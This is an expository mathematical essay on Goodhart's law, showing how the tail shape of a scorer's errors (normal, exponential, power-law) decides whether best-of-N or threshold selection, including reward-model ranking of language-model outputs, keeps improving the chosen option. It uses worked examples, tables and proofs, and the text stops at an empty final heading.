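# How the shape of a model's errors decides whether its top-scoring choice is a good one

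## What happens when the highest-scoring option is chosen

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people use it to guide their decisions. The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers put pressure on them. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Researchers have since applied the idea to school tests, citation counts, recommendations on social networks and the training of AI systems.

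Goodhart's law doesn't specify how quickly or how badly a measure fails, and people often select on flawed measures without bad results. One narrow version of the problem does have exact answers. Someone has many options and can't observe how good each one is, so they score them all with an imperfect model and take the top scorer. How good that option is likely to be, and whether the choice gets better or worse as the number of candidates grows, depend heavily on how fast the probability of an error falls as the error gets larger. People rarely measure this.

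### Value, error and score

Take a basketball scout who watches each of several hundred strangers play one trial game. What the scout wants to know is how many points a player would average over a season. What the scout sees is the number of points in the trial, which also reflects luck, a weak opponent or a sore ankle. Write V for the true value (the season average), U for the score (the points in the trial) and X for the error, the amount by which the score exceeds the true value. Then

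U = V + X.

This equation holds for any score, because X is just the difference between the score and the true value. We can draw conclusions from it only by making assumptions about X. The usual starting assumption is that X is independent of V, so good and bad players are equally likely to have a lucky night, and equally lucky when they do. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study the same model in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, using citation counts as a proxy for how good a scientist is, which is harder to measure.

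In an even simpler case, which later sections also use, half of all options are worth 1 and half are worth 0. Each option's score is its value plus an independent error. Among the options that score above some level t, what share is worth 1?

A good option scores above t when its error exceeds t − 1. A bad option needs an error above t. The two groups are equally large to begin with, so

share of good options = P(X > t − 1) / [P(X > t − 1) + P(X > t)].

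Good options have an advantage of 1, and whether the highest-scoring option is good depends on how much that advantage matters when t is large.

### Two ways to select

Researchers model selection in two ways. One is best-of-N, which draws N options at random and keeps the one with the highest score. It is a common way to get better answers from a language model. The model writes N answers to the same question, a reward model (a second network trained on human or automatic judgements to score outputs) rates them, and the user sees the top one.

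The other way is to keep every option that scores above a threshold t and ask how good those options are on average. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses this setup, with a regulator who permits only system states that score above the threshold.

The two models give similar results. If t is set so that one option in N exceeds it, the best of N draws lands above t with probability 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N, which is about 63% for large N, and it lands in the top 5/N of all scores more than 99% of the time. Raising N and raising t therefore both strengthen selection, and it is usually safe to work with whichever model makes the calculation easier.

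### Why average accuracy reveals little about the winner

Best-of-N has a neat exact formula. Describe each option by its score quantile u, the fraction of all options that score lower, so that the top 1% of scores begins at u = 0.99. Let Q(u) be the mean true value of the options at quantile u. A draw at quantile u wins if the other N − 1 draws all fall below it, which happens with probability u^(N−1), and any of the N draws might be the winner. The expected true value of the winner is therefore

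V_N = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao et al., 2026) builds an analysis of reward models on this identity, which it credits to earlier work by Khalaf and colleagues. For N = 1, the weight N·u^(N−1) is flat, and V_1 is the average over all options. As N grows, the weight concentrates near u = 1. At N = 64, the top 1% of scores carries 1 − 0.99^64 of the weight, so the winner comes from that 1% about 47% of the time.

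An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that in the half-good, half-bad pool an option at quantile u is good with probability u. That is a decent scorer. It ranks a random good option above a random bad one 83% of the time, and with N = 64 the winner is good 98% of the time. Now spoil the scorer in one place only, by making every option in the top 1% worthless. The ranking test hardly registers the damage and gives 81% instead of 83%. The winner is another matter:

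| Draws (N) | Winner good, sound scorer | Winner good, spoiled scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 89% | 81% |
| 64 | 98% | 51% |
| 500 | 99.8% | under 1% |

A real scorer won't necessarily fail in this way, although some cases in drug screening come close. But a test that averages over the whole pool can't rule this failure out.

Score and true value can also be highly correlated over the whole pool but weakly correlated among the top scorers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that under independent error the correlation over the whole pool is 1/√(1 + ε²), where ε² is the variance of the error divided by the variance of the value. A correlation of 0.9, which most people would be happy with, means that the error has a little under a quarter of the variance of the value. But they find that among the top scorers alone, the correlation can shrink towards zero or even turn negative as the group narrows, depending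 on the tail of the error distribution.

Two more things follow from the identity. The first concerns the value of one more draw. A new draw changes the result only if it beats the current best, and what it then adds is the change in Q between the two quantiles. Gui and colleagues write this as

V_(N+1) − V_N = ∫₀¹ u^N·(1 − u) dQ(u).

A larger N can make the best-of-N choice worse only if Q falls somewhere, and the drop shows up only once N is large enough to reach it. A defect in the top millionth of scores affects about one in 10,000 choices at N = 100 and 63% of choices at N = 1,000,000.

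Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores. Replacing every score by its logarithm, or squashing all scores into the range from 0 to 1, doesn't change which option wins, so compressing widely spread scores doesn't improve the choice. A long tail in the scores doesn't prove that the errors are a problem, because the tail may come from the values. The quality of the choice depends on how large the errors get compared with the differences in value.

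### Light, exponential and heavy tails

The tail of the error X is the probability P(X > x), as a function of x, when x is large. We can compare tails by the probability that an error greater than x is also greater than x + 1.

The chance that an error already above x is also above x + 1 depends on the error's distribution. For a normal error with standard deviation 1, the chance is 14% at x = 1 and 0.9% at x = 4, and it keeps falling towards zero. For an exponential error, with tail e^(−x), it is 37% at every x, a property statisticians call memorylessness. For a power law with tail x^(−3), defined for x above 1, it starts at 12.5%, below the normal's 14%, then climbs towards 100%, reaching 51% at x = 4 and 97% at x = 100.

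This conditional probability is exactly what the half-good, half-bad pool calls for. Write r for the chance that an error above t − 1 also exceeds t. Dividing the earlier formula through by P(X > t − 1) gives

share of good options = 1/(1 + r),

so the share tends to 100%, to a fixed figure between 50% and 100%, or back to 50%, according to whether r tends to 0, stays put, or tends to 1.

An error X is heavy-tailed if its tail falls more slowly than every exponential, meaning that e^(λx)·P(X > x) grows without limit for any λ > 0 (leaving aside some irregular tails). Power laws are heavy-tailed, and so is the log-normal, the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm is normal. All other errors are light-tailed, including normal and bounded ones. Exponential tails are technically light too, but they are on the boundary and behave differently enough to need their own name.

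Proofs about heavy tails mostly need a slightly stronger property. An error is subexponential if, for two independent draws X₁ and X₂,

P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X₁ > x) → 2 as x → ∞.

The factor of 2 appears because either draw could be the large one. The chance that at least one of them exceeds x is about 2·P(X₁ > x), so the condition means that a very large sum almost always comes from one very large draw and one ordinary one. Wealth behaves roughly like this. If two strangers own a billion dollars between them, one of them almost certainly owns nearly all of it, and the other probably isn't rich. Heights behave differently, because two strangers whose heights add up to 4.1 metres are most likely both tall.

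The sum of two standard normal draws exceeds 6 more than 5,000 times as often as the condition would suggest, because the most likely way to reach 6 is for both draws to be near 3. A score is also a sum, of V and X, so a very high score may combine good value and good luck, or it may come almost entirely from one of them.

The heavy-tailed distributions that come up in practice are subexponential as well. Exceptions exist, but it takes some effort to construct one.

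### How large the largest error gets

Another way to look at the tail is to ask how large the biggest of N errors will be. There is a classical theorem about this, due to Fisher, Tippett and Gnedenko. Let M_N be the largest of N independent draws from the same distribution. Suppose that some constants a_N > 0 and b_N exist for which (M_N − b_N)/a_N settles down, as N grows, to a fixed distribution that isn't just a single point. Then, up to shifting and stretching, that limit has one of only three forms:

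- Gumbel, with P(Z ≤ z) = exp(−e^(−z)). Maxima of normal and exponential draws end up here.
- Fréchet, with P(Z ≤ z) = exp(−z^(−a)) for z > 0. This is the limit for power laws.
- Weibull, with P(Z ≤ z) = exp(−(−z)^a) for z < 0. It covers many bounded distributions, such as the uniform.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) uses the theorem to compare a language model's highest-scoring correct answer with its highest-scoring wrong one. It matches light tails with the Gumbel limit and heavy tails with the Fréchet limit. This is a useful first approximation but not exact, because the log-normal is heavy-tailed and its maxima still tend to the Gumbel form. Normal and log-normal errors therefore share a limit type, even though they lead to very different choices under hard selection. Telling them apart also requires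 the constants a_N and b_N, which together describe how fast the maximum grows and how much it varies.

As a rule of thumb, the largest of N draws lies near the level x that one draw in N exceeds, so solving N·P(X > x) = 1 for x gives its growth rate. For the exponential, N·e^(−x) = 1 gives x = ln N. For a power law with tail x^(−a), N·x^(−a) = 1 gives x = N^(1/a). For the normal, the tail is roughly e^(−x²/2), apart from a slowly changing factor, which gives x ≈ √(2 ln N).

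| Error | Largest of N, roughly | N = 100 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | √(2 ln N) | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | ln N | 4.6 | 13.8 |
| Power law, tail x^(−3) | N^(1/3) | 4.6 | 100 |
| Power law, tail x^(−2) | N^(1/2) | 10 | 1,000 |

The figures for the normal distribution are a bit high because the rough formula converges slowly. Yano and colleagues give the standard correction, which subtracts (ln ln N + ln 4π)/(2√(2 ln N)) and lowers them to 2.4 and 4.8.

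The largest of 100 errors is typically about the same size under the exponential and the x^(−3) power law, so someone who looked only at that error couldn't tell the two apart. At a million draws, the largest error is about 14 under the exponential and about 100 under the power law. The outcome of hard selection therefore depends on a part of the error distribution that modest testing almost never reaches.

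Which option scores highest also depends on the gap between the largest error and the second largest. For normal errors, the average gap shrinks from about 0.4 at N = 100 to about 0.2 at a million. For exponential errors it is 1 at every N, and for the x^(−3) power law it grows from about 2 to about 45 over the same range. If the options differ in value by at most 1, a difference of 1 will often decide which one scores highest when errors are normal, because the largest errors are so close together. When errors follow the power law, one option's error is usually so much larger than the rest that its value doesn't affect the outcome.

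### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the foundations of AI, split Goodhart's law into four mechanisms in *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) and later refined them in a paper with Manheim. Two of the four arise from selection alone. The other two are causal Goodhart, which also requires someone to intervene on the measure, and adversarial Goodhart, which also requires an opponent who games it.

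Regressional Goodhart is the shortfall that arises because selecting on a noisy score also selects for noise. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate it with the additive model and normally distributed noise. A high score probably reflects both true value and luck, so the true value will on average be lower than the score. Regression to the mean and the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize, are both instances of this. Garrabrant's example is height in basketball. Height helps, but the best player when he wrote was only 6′3″, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good.

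Garrabrant considers regressional Goodhart the most benign of the four mechanisms and also the hardest to avoid, since it appears whenever the score and the goal aren't identical. He advises still picking the highest-scoring option but expecting its true value to be lower than its score. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents, also treats the problem as mild and recommends Bayesian updating as the remedy. The advice is sound, and the word "benign" fits, when the noise is normal. But the definition of regressional Goodhart doesn't mention the tail of the noise, and with heavy-tailed noise the very highest-scoring options can be worse bets than options that score somewhat lower.

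In extremal Goodhart, choosing the highest score fails because options with extreme scores differ in kind from those on which score and value agreed. Garrabrant's example is Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″. Wadlow owed his height to a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet. A basketball scout who searched for the tallest person in the world would have found someone for whom the link between height and basketball ability no longer held, not just a slightly overrated player.

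Garrabrant also gives a geometrical version, in which U and V are positively correlated normal quantities and every point outside a circle of large radius n is discarded. We then sample k points and keep the one with the highest U. As k grows, both U and V improve at first because they are correlated. But the point of the circle with the highest possible U has U = n and V = 0, and with enough samples the chosen point ends up close to it, because the circle's boundary now determines the choice instead of the correlation.

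Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways extremal Goodhart can arise. In the first, the scorer is a simplification that fits well where the data lie and badly elsewhere, like a straight line fitted to a relationship that curves further out. In the second, the relationship itself changes. For example, a wind gauge may track damage accurately up to its design limit but read too low in any stronger wind, and no amount of data from ordinary days would reveal the problem. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and concludes that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate. In terms of U = V + X, extremal Goodhart means dropping the assumption that the error X behaves the same way for every option.

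### Independent error never makes the choice worse than random

While that assumption holds, there is a floor under how badly selection can go. The proof is short.

Suppose X is independent of V and the selector keeps the options with U > t. An option of value v passes if X > t − v, which has probability w(v) = P(X > t − v). This probability never falls as v rises, because a larger v lowers the threshold t − v. Selection thus reweights the pool in favour of better options, and the mean value of those that pass is E[V·w(V)] / E[w(V)].

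To compare this with the plain mean, draw two options independently, with values V and V′. The differences V − V′ and w(V) − w(V′) never have opposite signs, so their product is never negative, and neither is its average. Multiplying out the average gives

2·(E[V·w(V)] − E[V]·E[w(V)]) ≥ 0,

and dividing by 2·E[w(V)] turns this into E[V | U > t] ≥ E[V]. The same holds for best-of-N. The winner is an option that has passed a threshold, namely the best score among its N − 1 rivals, and the argument works for whatever threshold the rivals happen to set.

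In the half-good, half-bad pool, P(X > t − 1) is at least as large as P(X > t), so the share of good options among those scoring above t can't fall below a half.

The proof makes no assumption about the tail, so the floor holds even if the error is biased, lopsided or so heavy-tailed that its variance is infinite. The proof does require independence, because it needs w(v) to rise with v. If bad options had more widely spread errors than good ones, w(v) could fall as v rises, and selection could then do worse than the pool average.

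This lower bound is also weak. It compares the selected option only with a random pick, so harder selection could still do worse than gentler selection. For example, the choice could be excellent at N = 50 and only average at N = 1,000,000. How bad an average option is depends on the pool. If the scout's choice were only as good as a random pick from several hundred strangers, the trial games would have been a waste of time.

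## Normally distributed error: harder selection keeps improving the choice

When true values and errors are both normal, selecting harder always raises the expected true value of the choice. The score still overstates the winner's true value, and the winner usually isn't the best option in the pool, but neither problem makes it a mistake to select harder.

### Estimating value from a score

Suppose V and X are independent and normal, each with mean zero. Then the expected true value of an option with score u is

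E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

To derive this, call the fraction k and look at the leftover V − kU. Its covariance with the score is Var(V) − k·(Var(V) + Var(X)), which is zero by the choice of k. Two jointly normal quantities with zero covariance are independent, so the score carries no information about the leftover, whose mean stays at zero. That leaves ku as the expected value of V. The leftover has variance (1 − k)·Var(V) at every score, so an enormous score leaves exactly as much doubt about the value as an ordinary one. (If the error is normal but correlated with value, k becomes Cov(V, U)/Var(U), which can be negative.)

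With equal variances, k is a half. If luck in a single game varies as much as ability does between players, a player who scores 10 points above the mean in the trial should average about 5 above it over the season.

The split is even because two large normal draws are much more likely than one very large draw and one near zero. If value and error both have variance 1, a score of 6 is about 8,100 times as likely to come from a value of 3 and an error of 3 as from a value of 0 and an error of 6. A very high score therefore almost always comes partly from real value.

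Shrinking the scores changes the ranking only when some options have noisier scores than others. If the scout watches one player for four games and averages the results, the error variance drops to a quarter and k rises to 0.8. An average of 2 over four games predicts a value of 1.6, while a score of 3 in a single game predicts only 1.5.

### What the noise costs

If value and error both have variance 1, the scores have standard deviation √2, so the highest of N scores averages √2 times the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. On average, half of that highest score is value and half is error.

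| Draws (N) | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Best true value in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

The last column shows the value someone would get by choosing with full knowledge of true value. The winner's true value is 71% of that value in every row. In general, this fraction equals the correlation between score and value over the whole pool, which is 1/√2 here. If the correlation were 0.9, the winner would have 90% of the value in the last column, however many options the model ranked.

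This is the mildest form of regressional Goodhart, since the selector loses a constant fraction of the value and harder selection never makes the choice worse on average. Because of the noise, it takes about 3,000 options to match the best of 100 perfectly observed ones. A selector who takes the winning score at face value overestimates the winner by 1.77 at N = 100 and by 3.44 at a million. The choice nearly doubles in value over the same range, but someone who tracked only the overestimate might conclude that the search was going wrong.

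### Why the top scorer is seldom the best option

An option with a true value of 1.77 would rank about fifth in a pool of 100. A value of 2.72 would rank about 33rd among 10,000, and 3.44 about 290th among a million. As the pool grows from 100 to a million, the typical winner moves from the top 5% to the top 0.03%, but the number of better options passed over grows from about four to about 290. The chance that the top scorer is the best option falls from about 23% to about 3%.

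People often call this effect "the tails come apart", after *Why the tails come apart*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Thrasymachus. When score and value are positively correlated, a scatter plot of score against value forms a tilted ellipse, and its rightmost point isn't its highest. Very few options have the best values, and each would also need a favorable error to get the top score. Slightly worse options are much more numerous, so one of them will probably have an error large enough to outscore the best ones.

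We can't infer much from the effect about whether to trust a ranking. A noisy trial game is a poor way to find the single best player in the country, but it does work for finding a very good player, and more candidates make it work better.

### Falling correlation, rising value

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a result that seems to contradict this. Let ε² again be the error variance divided by the value variance. For normal value and normal error, the correlation between score and value within the top fraction α of scores behaves, as α shrinks, like

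1 / (ε·√(2 ln(1/α) − ln ln(1/α²) − ln 2π)),

which tends to zero. The square root is roughly the cut-off score measured in standard deviations. It grows very slowly, so the correlation falls very slowly too. With both variances equal to 1, the exact figures are:

| Options kept | Mean true value | Standard deviation of scores | Correlation of score and value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
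| Top 1% | 1.88 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 2.80 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Top 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.50 | 0.27 | 0.19 |

The measure appears to stop working while the options it picks keep improving. The third column shows that, inside every group, one more point of score still predicts half a point more of true value. But as the top group narrows, its scores become nearly equal and account for less of the variation in value, while the leftover V − kU varies as much as ever. Correlation compares these two sources of variation and doesn't measure how good the group is.

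Similarly, the order of the trial's ten highest scorers would barely predict how well each plays in the season, but the ten would still be much better on average than the players the scout sent home. So a weak correlation among finalists is poor evidence that the selection failed.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the normal case a very weak Goodhart's law. Elsewhere they use "weak" for cases in which further optimisation is useless, but here it remains useful because the mean value grows without limit. They also suggest that the selector is essentially fine as long as the selected fraction α stays above roughly exp(−1/(2ε²)). For a correlation of 0.99 over the whole pool, this allows selection down to about one option in 50 billion. At that limit the correlation within the selected group is still about 0.7, and selecting even harder does no harm.

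### Other errors with very light tails

The straight-line formula needs normality, but the unlimited growth doesn't. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if V and X are independent and

P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) → 0 as t → ∞,

then E[V | U > t] grows without limit for any V that has a finite mean and no upper bound. Normal errors meet this condition, and so does any error with a tail like e^(−x^b) for b above 1. Exponential errors don't, because their ratio stays fixed.

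The proof picks any level c and compares options worth less than c with options worth more than c + 1. An option in the lower group passes the threshold only if its error exceeds t − c. For the upper group an error above t − c − 1 is always enough. Among the options that pass, the ratio of lower to upper is therefore at most

[P(X > t − c) / P(X > t − c − 1)] · [P(V < c) / P(V > c + 1)].

The second factor is fixed, and it is finite because V has no upper bound. The first factor tends to zero by assumption, so the lower group's share of the selection also tends to zero. Selection under independent error never lowers the mean within the lower group, so a few terrible options can't drag the average down. The average must therefore eventually exceed c. Since this holds for any c, the average grows without limit.

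Kwa and colleagues present the theorem as generalising a consequence of an earlier result on reward models, the "Regressional Goodhart Identity", which is the formula for E[V | U = u] given above. The identity is exact when value and error are both normal, and approximate when value is normal and the error stays within a very narrow range. It implies that expected value rises without limit as the score does. The theorem establishes this without requiring value to be normal, but it does not give the rate of growth.

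The missing rate can matter a great deal, because a limit that holds in theory can be out of reach of any actual search. Suppose that one option in a billion is worth 1, the rest are worth 0, and the error is normal with standard deviation 1. The score must reach about 21 before an option is as likely to be good as bad, and fewer than one draw in 10^90 scores that high.

Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-N for N from 1 to 65,536, with the standard deviation of true value set to twice that of the error. With normal errors, the winner's true value rose steadily with N, whether the true values came from a normal distribution or a heavier-tailed t-distribution. This confirms the mathematics at realistic values of N, but it isn't evidence about real scorers, because the experimenters chose the error distribution.

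### When every step is an improvement

The theorem is only about the limit, so the share of good options can still fall over some range as the threshold t rises. Suppose the error in the half-good, half-bad pool is normal with standard deviation 1, except that a glitch adds 5 points to one score in twenty, regardless of value. The tail of this error is as light as a normal tail, and the theorem's condition holds. Good options make up 74% of those scoring above t = 2, 54% above t = 4, and 87% above t = 7. The share falls at first because most options scoring around 4 are worthless ones with a glitch.

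Gui and colleagues identify the exact condition that rules out such dips when values are bounded. The error must be log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density p never curves upwards. To see why, take an option with score s that is worth either a or b, with b the larger. The odds in favour of b are the odds before scoring multiplied by p(s − b)/p(s − a). Let h(x) be the rate at which ln p falls at x. As s rises, the logarithm of the odds changes at the rate

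h(s − a) − h(s − b).

To reach a score of s, the worse option always needs the larger error, s − a. Log-concavity means that h never decreases, so h is at least as large at the worse option's error as at the better option's, and a higher score never shifts the odds towards the worse option. If h decreases somewhere, as it does between the two humps of the glitchy error, then for some pair of values a higher score can shift the odds towards the worse option.

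The same argument covers pools with more than two values. Expected true value then never falls as the score rises, and by the marginal-value identity an extra draw can't lower the expected value of the best-of-N winner. For normal error with standard deviation σ, Gui and colleagues also give the slope:

d/ds E[V | U = s] = Var(V | U = s) / σ².

The expected value rises quickly with the score while there is still much uncertainty about the value, and levels off as that uncertainty disappears. When the values are normally distributed, the uncertainty is the same at every score, so the earlier formula is a straight line.

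In the half-good, half-bad pool with plain normal error of standard deviation 1, h(x) is simply x, and the odds that an option with score s is good are e^(s − 1/2) to 1. Each extra point of score multiplies them by e, or about 2.7. The share of good options among those scoring above t rises accordingly:

| Threshold t | Good options above t | Options that score above t |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 1 in 3 |
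| 4 | 97.7% | 1 in 1,400 |
| 9 | 99.98% | 1 in 3 million billion |

The failure rate falls slowly as the number of draws, N, increases. The best-of-N winner is bad about 7% of the time at N = 100 and about 0.6% at N = 1,000,000, so ten thousand times as many draws cut the failure rate by a factor of about twelve. Gui and colleagues show that under normal error the rate falls more slowly than any power of N.

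## Exponential error: selection stops helping but does no harm

With exponential error, the odds that an option is good rise with its score to a certain level and then stay there, however strong the selection, whereas with normal error every extra point of score raises them.

Give every score in the half-good, half-bad pool an exponential error with mean 1. At every threshold t above 1, good options are then e times as likely to pass as bad ones, and

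share of good options = e/(1 + e) ≈ 73%.

| Threshold t | Good options above t | Options that score above t |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | all |
| 0.5 | 62% | 80% |
| 1 | 73% | 68% |
| 5 | 73% | 1 in 80 |
| 10 | 73% | 1 in 12,000 |

Selection helps only by removing options that score below 1. An exponential error is never negative, so good options always score at least 1, and anything lower must be bad. These low scorers make up 32% of the pool. Among the remaining options, score is unrelated to value, so an option that scores 10 is no more likely to be good than one that scores 2.

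This happens because exponential errors are memoryless. Good and bad options need errors of different sizes to reach a score of t, but among the options that reach it, the amount by which the score exceeds t has the same distribution for both. Choosing the highest scorer among them therefore amounts to choosing at random.

The best-of-N winner is always bad if all N scores fall below 1, which happens with probability 0.32^N, and is good 73% of the time otherwise. Its probability of being good is therefore 0.73·(1 − 0.32^N), which is about 50% for one draw, 66% for two, 72% for four and 73% for eight or more.

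The share of good options can level off at a high value if the mean error is small. With a mean error of 1/λ, the share levels off at e^λ/(1 + e^λ), which is 99.3% for a mean error of 0.2 and 55% for a mean error of 5.

### Values spread evenly between 0 and 1

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a similar result for true values that are uniform between 0 and 1, again with exponential error of mean 1/λ. At a threshold t of 1 or more, an option of value v passes with probability e^(−λ(t−v)), which equals e^(−λt)·e^(λv). The factor e^(−λt) is the same for every option, so raising t thins out the whole pool evenly and leaves the mix of values alone. Averaging v with weights e^(λv) gives, in a slightly simplified form,

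E[V | U > t] = 1/(1 − e^(−λ)) − 1/λ for every t ≥ 1.

Within any such group, the correlation between score and value is exactly zero.

| λ | Correlation over the whole pool | Plateau starts at | Mean true value on the plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | top 63% | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.82 | top 20% | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.94 | top 10% | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.9994 | top 1% | 0.99 |

With λ = 10, the score looks excellent over the whole pool, yet the top 1 in 1,000 options are worth no more on average than the top 10%. They are still worth 0.90 on average, out of a possible 1. When errors are small, the average value levels off about one mean error below the best possible value.

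This is what El-Mhamdi and Hoang mean by a weak Goodhart's law. (Their paper also states the result in terms of the noise ratio ε, but the conversion appears to misplace a factor of √12. For a uniform value it should be λ = √12/ε.)

### The general rule for bounded values

The weights e^(λv) turn up for many other errors too. Gui and colleagues prove a theorem that covers normal, exponential and heavy-tailed errors with one formula. As before, let p be the density of the error and h(x) the rate at which ln p falls at x. The theorem needs these conditions:

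- The error is independent of the true value, and its density is positive everywhere, with a logarithm smooth enough to have a slope almost everywhere.
- True values lie in a fixed range, and values arbitrarily close to the top of the range have a positive probability.
- As x grows, h(x) tends to a limit λ, which may be zero or infinite.

Then, as the score s grows,

E[V | U = s] → E[V·e^(λV)] / E[e^(λV)].

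To see where this comes from, look at all the options with score s. Options of value v appear among them in proportion to their frequency in the pool times p(s − v), the density of the error they need. Dividing by p(s), which is the same for all of them, turns that density into the weight

p(s − v)/p(s) = exp(∫ h(x) dx), with the integral running from s − v to s.

Because values lie in a fixed range, this interval never gets wider than a fixed length. When s is large, h is close to λ along the whole interval, so the integral is close to λv and the weight is close to e^(λv). (The one-sided exponential breaks the condition that the density be positive everywhere, but the argument still works once s exceeds the best possible value.)

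If λ is zero, every weight tends to 1 and the selected options have the same mix of values as the original pool. If λ is infinite, as it is for normal error, the larger error that a worse option needs becomes ever less likely relative to the error that a better option needs, so only options near the best possible value remain.

Gui and colleagues call this "explaining away", because each extra unit of value reduces the error needed to explain a high score by one unit. Far out in an exponential tail, that reduction makes the score e^λ times as probable, however high the score is. As the score rises, this factor grows without limit in a normal tail and approaches 1 in a power-law tail.

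| Error | h(x) for large x | λ | Limit of the mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation σ | x/σ² | infinite | best possible value |
| Exponential or Laplace, scale b | 1/b | 1/b | plateau |
| Logistic, scale b | close to 1/b | 1/b | plateau |
| Log-normal, standard parameters | (1 + ln x)/x | 0 | mean of the pool |
| Power law, tail x^(−a) | (a + 1)/x | 0 | mean of the pool |

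A Laplace error is an exponential error that can go in either direction. The logistic distribution is a bell curve that looks much like the normal but has exponential tails. In the half-good, half-bad pool, as selection gets stronger, the share of good options among those selected approaches 100% with normal errors of standard deviation 1, but levels off at 86% with logistic errors of the same standard deviation. With power-law or log-normal errors, very strong selection ends up no better than a random pick, although weaker selection can help considerably.

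When options are worth either 1 or 0, the rule is easiest to use in terms of odds: at the plateau, the odds that an option is good are e^λ times the original odds. If good options are rare, most of the top scorers can still be bad. With λ = 1 and 1% of options good, even the highest scorers are good only 2.7% of the time. Raising that to 50% would require errors with a mean of about 0.22.

Gui and colleagues suggest estimating λ from options already known to be bad. If those options are worth 0, their scores are their errors. One can then plot the logarithm of the share that score above x against x. If the line becomes straight, with slope −λ, the benefit of selection should level off. If it keeps getting steeper, selection should keep helping, and if it flattens out, the top scorers should eventually be no better than average. But the plot ends at the largest error in the sample, so it can't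 rule out a change of slope further out.

### A plateau can be lower than what came before it

As with the glitchy normal error, the share of good options can fall on the way to its limit. Suppose that in the half-good, half-bad pool, 95% of errors are exponential with mean 0.2 and the other 5% are exponential with mean 2. At t = 1, selection keeps about half the pool, and 96% of those options are good. At t = 2, it keeps 2.8% of the pool, and only 67% are good. The share then levels off at 62%, because nearly all the options that still pass have errors from the group with mean 2.

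This happens because h falls from near 5 to 0.5 as the error grows, so the error isn't log-concave. Plain exponential, Laplace and logistic errors are log-concave, so they never cause such a drop. If an error density is exactly exponential beyond some point, best-of-N also reaches its plateau quickly, because the remaining gap shrinks at least geometrically with N. More draws then take time and money but don't make the choice worse.

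### Values with no upper limit

Without a cap on true value, the result depends on whether value or error has the faster-falling tail. Let V be exponential with rate a and X exponential with rate b, so their means are 1/a and 1/b. Among options with score s, the density of a true value v between 0 and s is proportional to

e^(−av)·e^(−b(s−v)) = e^(−bs)·e^(−(a−b)v).

If a is larger than b, values have a thinner tail than errors. The true value of a high-scoring option is then roughly exponential with rate a − b, and its mean levels off at 1/(a − b) as the score rises. With a = 2 and b = 1, for example, the average value is 0.5 for a random option and 1 for a very high scorer.

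If a equals b, every split of the score between value and error is equally likely, so the expected value is s/2, which grows without limit as s increases. A score of 6 is as likely to come from a value of 0 and an error of 6 as from a value of 3 and an error of 3, whereas under normal distributions the even split was thousands of times more likely. If a is smaller than b, the expected value is about s − 1/(b − a) for large s, so nearly all of a very high score is value.

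When the rates are close, the plateau may not matter in practice, because any realistic search would stop long before reaching it. With a = 1.1 and b = 1, the expected value levels off at 10, eleven times the mean of the pool. But only one option in a million scores above 16, and at that score the expected value is still about 6.

### Pass/fail checks

Many selectors don't give graded scores. A programmer may ask a language model for several versions of a program and keep one that passes the unit tests, which run the code on sample inputs and compare the outputs with the right ones. The benefit of selection levels off here too, but this is because the tests give every passing program the same score and so can't rank them, not because of the tail of the error.

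Let p be the share of candidates that are correct, TPR the share of correct candidates that pass, and FPR the share of incorrect candidates that pass. Once at least one candidate has passed, a random one of those that pass is correct with probability

p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR).

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact success rate for N draws. If the candidates for a task are independent, it is the ceiling above times 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s is the chance that a single candidate passes. With p = 0.1, TPR = 0.9 and FPR = 0.02, s is 10.8% and the ceiling is 83%:

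| Draws (N) | At least one candidate is correct | The chosen candidate is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| 10 | 65% | 57% |
| 30 | 96% | 81% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 83% |

Drawing more candidates makes it more likely that at least one passes, but a candidate that passes is no more likely to be good. The half-good, half-bad pool with exponential error follows the same formula exactly. If a score above 1 counts as a pass, all the good options pass along with 37% of the bad ones, so 73% of the options that pass are good, as before.

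A pass multiplies the original odds by TPR/FPR, which is 45 here, just as an exponential plateau multiplies them by e^λ. Halving the FPR to 0.01 raises the ceiling from 83% to 91%, while increasing the TPR to 1 raises it only to 85%. A check that lets wrong answers through limits what any number of draws can achieve, while rejecting many correct answers mostly increases the number of draws needed.

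### Measured ceilings

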